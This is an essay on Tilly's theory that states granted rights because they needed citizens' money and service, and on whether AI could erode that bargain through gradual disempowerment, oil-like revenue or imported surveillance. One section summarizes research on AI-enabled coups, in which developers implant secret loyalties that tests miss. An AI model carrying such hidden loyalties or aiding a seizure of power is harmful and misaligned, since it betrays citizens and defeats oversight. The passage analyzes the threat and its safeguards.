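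Canada had been paying for the First World War with tariffs, consumption taxes, borrowing and a tax on war profits, and in April 1917 its finance minister still rejected an income tax. In May the government announced conscription. Trade unions and the left demanded a matching "conscription of wealth", and in July the government introduced an income tax bill.

Need for money alone does not explain the change, because the countries in the worst financial trouble did not tax the rich most. In *Democracy, War, and Wealth*, Scheve and Stasavage found strong evidence that mobilization raised inheritance taxes too, but little evidence that wider voting rights did. Even a weak administration can collect an inheritance tax, so a lack of tax officials cannot explain why extending the vote alone achieved so little.

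Elections may still have helped people turn military service into policy. When Scheve and Stasavage compared each country with its own past, mobilization raised the top tax rate by about 24 percentage points where elections were competitive and by about 1 point where they were not. A second method gave 16 and 11 points, a difference that could be due to chance. Dorr and Shin (2020) argue in *War, inequality, and taxation* that mass war raises taxes on the rich only where elites lack the economic resources to prevent it.

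Ukraine fits this history only partly. It has conscripted men on a large scale, but its military levy takes the same percentage from rich and poor. However, it has also taxed bank profits at 50 percent in some years.

A war fought mostly by machines would leave campaigners with a much weaker argument for taxing the rich, since they can't demand that the government conscript wealth too if it has conscripted no one. Scheve and Stasavage doubt that very high top tax rates will return without mass warfare, according to *Taxing the Rich*, EuropeNow's review of their later book. They think moderate increases are possible if people can point to other ways the state has treated them unequally. Tax breaks for AI data centers might become such a grievance, but they are unlikely to move voters as much as a draft would.

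### Replacing taxpayers, soldiers and officials

Military technology has already reduced the need for soldiers. Some researchers think AI could also reduce the need for taxpayers and officials, leaving citizens with little to bargain with.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues cite Tilly to support this argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They think people influence a state explicitly, through elections and public consultation, and implicitly, because the state cannot function without their work, taxes and willingness to obey. The implicit influence is possibly more important, in their view. AI could weaken the state's dependence on people in several places.

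- If AI does most of the work in an economy, governments will tax the profits from AI instead of wages. They will then have less reason to keep people educated and productive.
- If machines do the work of soldiers and police, a government will no longer have to worry that its forces will refuse an order or let it fall. Better surveillance would also help it stop protests early.
- If AI drafts and interprets laws, citizens may find them too complex to understand or challenge, and officials will have less room to use their own judgment.

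Citizens could lose bargaining power without anyone planning it. Kulveit and colleagues list competition between states among the main causes, because a government that insists on human soldiers and administrators may fall behind one that does not. Military rivalry, which made rulers in Tilly's Europe more dependent on their subjects, would then make governments less dependent on their citizens. People might still vote while the politicians they elect rely on AI to work out which laws to pass and how to word them.

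Drago and Laine make a similar argument about governments and companies in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). They say powerful organizations invest in ordinary people because those people produce taxes or profits, or can threaten the organization's hold on power. A state funded by AI revenue would lose the financial reason to invest, much as some oil states have little need to develop a taxable population. Even if people still wanted human teachers, the government would have less reason to pay for schools.

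They also describe a much older case in which a technology changed whom rulers needed. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could carry weapons made of it, and that elite dominated both the battlefield and society. Iron was plentiful enough to arm much of the population, so massed infantry replaced the chariot-riding elite and power became less concentrated. On this view, AI could concentrate power as bronze did if only a few people control the chips and models.

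Suppose a government collects 100 in taxes, 80 from ordinary people and 20 from a few large companies. A tax revolt that halves the people's payments would cost it 40, so it would rather make a concession that costs 15. If AI reverses the shares, so that the people pay 20 and the companies 80, the same revolt would cost only 10, and the government would refuse the concession. Bargaining power would shift from the people to the companies, which could now cost the government 40 by withholding half of their taxes.

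Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30 percent of state revenue in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. By this measure, the change has hardly begun in the United States. Most federal revenue there still comes from taxes on individuals' income and wages, and the 2025 tax law reduced what companies owe while they build data centers.

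### Coups with fewer accomplices

Citizens could also lose their influence suddenly. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organization Forethought argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a small group could use advanced AI to seize power, because it would need fewer people to cooperate.

A coup normally requires soldiers to occupy buildings and officials to carry out the new rulers' orders. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow detained the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, and sent tanks into the city, but the coup collapsed within three days. Elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament, whereas machines that obeyed the plotters would have done so.

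Davidson and his coauthors describe three ways AI could make a coup possible. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to that person instead of the law. Someone who helps build the systems could give them a secret loyalty that tests fail to detect. Or a few people could get exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion or cyberattacks. The researchers recommend that military AI refuse to help with a coup, that independent experts check it for hidden loyalties, and that no single person control it.

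Commanders may resist the first of these safeguards for the reason Judge Katsas gave in the Anthropic case, that an overly constrained model might fail them during an operation. A model that can refuse an illegal order might also refuse a legal one by mistake. Armies accept a similar risk with human soldiers, who must disobey clearly illegal orders, but they have centuries of experience judging how soldiers behave.

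Tilly's history supports the concern about personal loyalty. European governments gained from taking police forces away from individual patrons, and an AI force that obeyed one minister would undo that gain, even if the state owned every machine.

### Which steps Tilly's theory supports

The arguments about gradual disempowerment and the intelligence curse share a chain of steps, and Tilly's theory supports some much better than others.

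| Step | What Tilly's theory implies |
|---|---|
| Governments granted rights partly because they needed people's money and service | Supports it directly |
| AI lets governments do without most of that money and service | Does not address it, since this is a forecast about technology |
| Resistance then costs governments less, so they grant fewer new rights | Supports it |
| Governments take back rights they have already granted | Gives limited support, because earlier concessions constrained later rulers |
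| No one else gains the power to restrain them | Counts against it, because lenders and suppliers also won concessions |

The claim that citizens will lose existing rights when armies need fewer people is the part of the argument with the weakest historical support. Tilly explained how people won rights, but an institution can last for different reasons than it began. Stuurman also objects that representative assemblies came before the costly wars. If assemblies had other origins, a fall in the military's need for people would remove only one of their supports.

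### Merchants could also say no

A state can face strong limits on what its rulers can do even if it has little need for its own people as soldiers. The Dutch Republic did without conscription and hired many of its soldiers abroad, but its rulers needed money from merchants and other taxpayers, and assemblies controlled by wealthy townsmen decided on taxes.

But these limits mostly served the oligarchies that imposed them. Most Dutch people had no vote, and they paid heavy taxes on everyday goods such as beer and bread. If AI developers, chipmakers and their investors take the place of the Dutch merchants, a government may still have to bargain with them, but ordinary citizens may be left out.

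AI developers' interests can overlap with everyone else's. Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans was what Tilly called a withdrawal of expertise, and it would have protected people who had no say in the contract. It achieved little because other developers accepted the Pentagon's terms. Lenders had a similar problem when a king could borrow elsewhere. A company's refusal is also unreliable protection, because its owners can change their minds or its rivals can overtake it.

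### Fifty years without a draft

Elections and courts can outlast the military need that helped create them. Britain stopped calling up conscripts in 1960 and the United States ended its draft in 1973, but neither took the vote away from the young men it no longer conscripted. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948 and has remained a democracy since.

Democracies also have supports that don't depend on a mass army. Parties that expect to lose some elections want fair rules, companies want courts that enforce contracts, and many officials believe they should obey the law.

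Taxes on the rich have been less durable. The top rate of American federal income tax was 70 percent when the draft ended, 28 percent in 1988, and 37 percent in 2026. Other causes contributed, including worries about economic growth, but Scheve and Stasavage point out that opponents of high taxes had raised those worries for more than a century. In their view, the argument for equal sacrifice became less persuasive as the world wars receded into the past.

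The end of the draft is therefore reassuring about voting rights, but less so about what voters can obtain. It is also only a partial test of the argument about AI, because the United States still needed taxpayers, workers and officials after it stopped needing conscripts. The argument about AI concerns a state that needs few people in any of these roles.

### Oil money and democracy

Oil exporters come closer to that situation, and Norway is the usual counterexample to the idea that rents destroy democracy. Its oil fund is worth over $300,000 per citizen, and it remains one of the world's most democratic countries. Drago and Laine answer that Norway had a stable democracy and a capable, honest bureaucracy before it found oil, which few countries can copy. They cite Masi and Ricciuti (2019), who found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil but that those that were already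 relatively strong democracies did not.

This answer is more encouraging than Drago and Laine suggest. The United States, Britain and most of the European Union were also democracies before AI became important, so they have at least part of what protected Norway. But oil supplies only about 30 percent of Norway's state revenue, so the government still needs its taxpayers. We therefore can't learn from Norway what would happen to a democracy that could do without them.

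Oil-rich autocracies differ widely in how well they provide for their citizens. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, when infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea was still 109 per thousand. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute generous welfare in oil-rich autocracies to rulers' fear of revolt, and Oman's sultan had faced a serious rebellion until the mid-1970s.

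Oman's history supports Tilly's view that resistance matters, even where the ruler does not need taxes. But Omanis got clinics and schools, not control of the government. Drago and Laine also expect this kind of bargain to fail once AI helps rulers detect threats early. That seems plausible for organized plots but less certain for a sudden mass protest, which may have no plan to discover.

### Armies still need people

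*Gradual Disempowerment* and similar accounts assume that AI will keep improving without interruption, as *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes. So far this has been largely true for office work and programming, but replacing soldiers also requires machines that can hold a trench, repair a vehicle under fire and evacuate the wounded.

Ukraine uses more drones than almost any army in history and still has about a million people in uniform. If the population under its control is around 30 million, that is about 3 percent, close to the average for great powers in twentieth-century wars. Ukraine still needs soldiers, even though drones have changed how they fight.

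However, governments that need soldiers do not always grant them political rights. Russia has attracted most of its recruits with large bonuses. These payments are also a concession, but they go to individuals and end with the contract, while a right to vote or to appeal to a court can protect people who never served.

### States that import military AI

Many governments will buy military AI from abroad. Tilly thought outside supply could free an army from the bargains that had restrained European armies. He had in mind former colonies where a great power supplied weapons and training, and where officers had the means and a strong incentive to take over the government.

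Trade in surveillance AI offers a partial test. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,636 deals from 2008 to 2021, collected mostly from company announcements and news reports. China exported the most, with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. The table shows the average number of deals per importing country.

| Seller | Mature democracies | Weak democracies and autocracies |
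|---|---|---|
| All countries | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| China's share | 9% | 26% |

Beraja and colleagues found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than mature democracies to import surveillance AI, especially from China, when they compared these deals with trade in products such as robots and genomic equipment. American exports showed no such political pattern. This comparison accounts for mature democracies buying more advanced technology of every kind, including more surveillance AI in total.

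Weak democracies and autocracies were also more likely to buy from China in years of unrest. Their purchases had not been rising unusually beforehand, and the same increase did not appear in mature democracies or in purchases of other advanced technologies. *AI-tocracy*, an earlier study by the same team, found a similar response to unrest inside China. Cameras give modern rulers another way to respond to revolt, besides concessions such as the courts or assemblies that European rulers might have had to offer.

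These purchases coincided with a decline in the quality of political institutions, but the study does not show that the cameras caused it. A ruler who is already dismantling democracy may buy surveillance equipment as part of the same effort. Facial recognition is also used mainly by police, so the study is better evidence about control of the population than about armies. It counts deals but does not measure their size.

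Myanmar is a more direct example, which Beraja and colleagues mention briefly. In December 2020 its elected government began installing cameras that could recognize faces and license plates in the capital, in a project that used equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. The army seized power less than two months later and took over the system. It also had aircraft and other weapons from Russia and China. The cameras gave the army a tool it had not needed public consent to obtain, but they did not cause the coup, since the army had dominated the country for most of the time since 1962.

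Myanmar's army imported technology but still needed people. In February 2024, after rebels had captured large areas, it began to enforce a 2010 conscription law, and many young people fled abroad or joined the rebels. The army's need for soldiers has brought young people few political concessions. When it held elections from December 2025, it excluded the party that had won the previous election by a landslide.

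A foreign supplier also gains some of the power that citizens lose. An army can use imported rifles for decades, but a supplier can cut off a closed AI model within hours, as Anthropic's foreign customers discovered in June 2026.

Some of those who supply a state's war effort use their power to demand restraint. In July 2025 President Zelensky signed a law that put Ukraine's two main anti-corruption agencies under the control of the prosecutor general. Thousands protested during the war, and European officials warned that their financial support depended on the rule of law. Parliament restored the agencies' independence nine days later.
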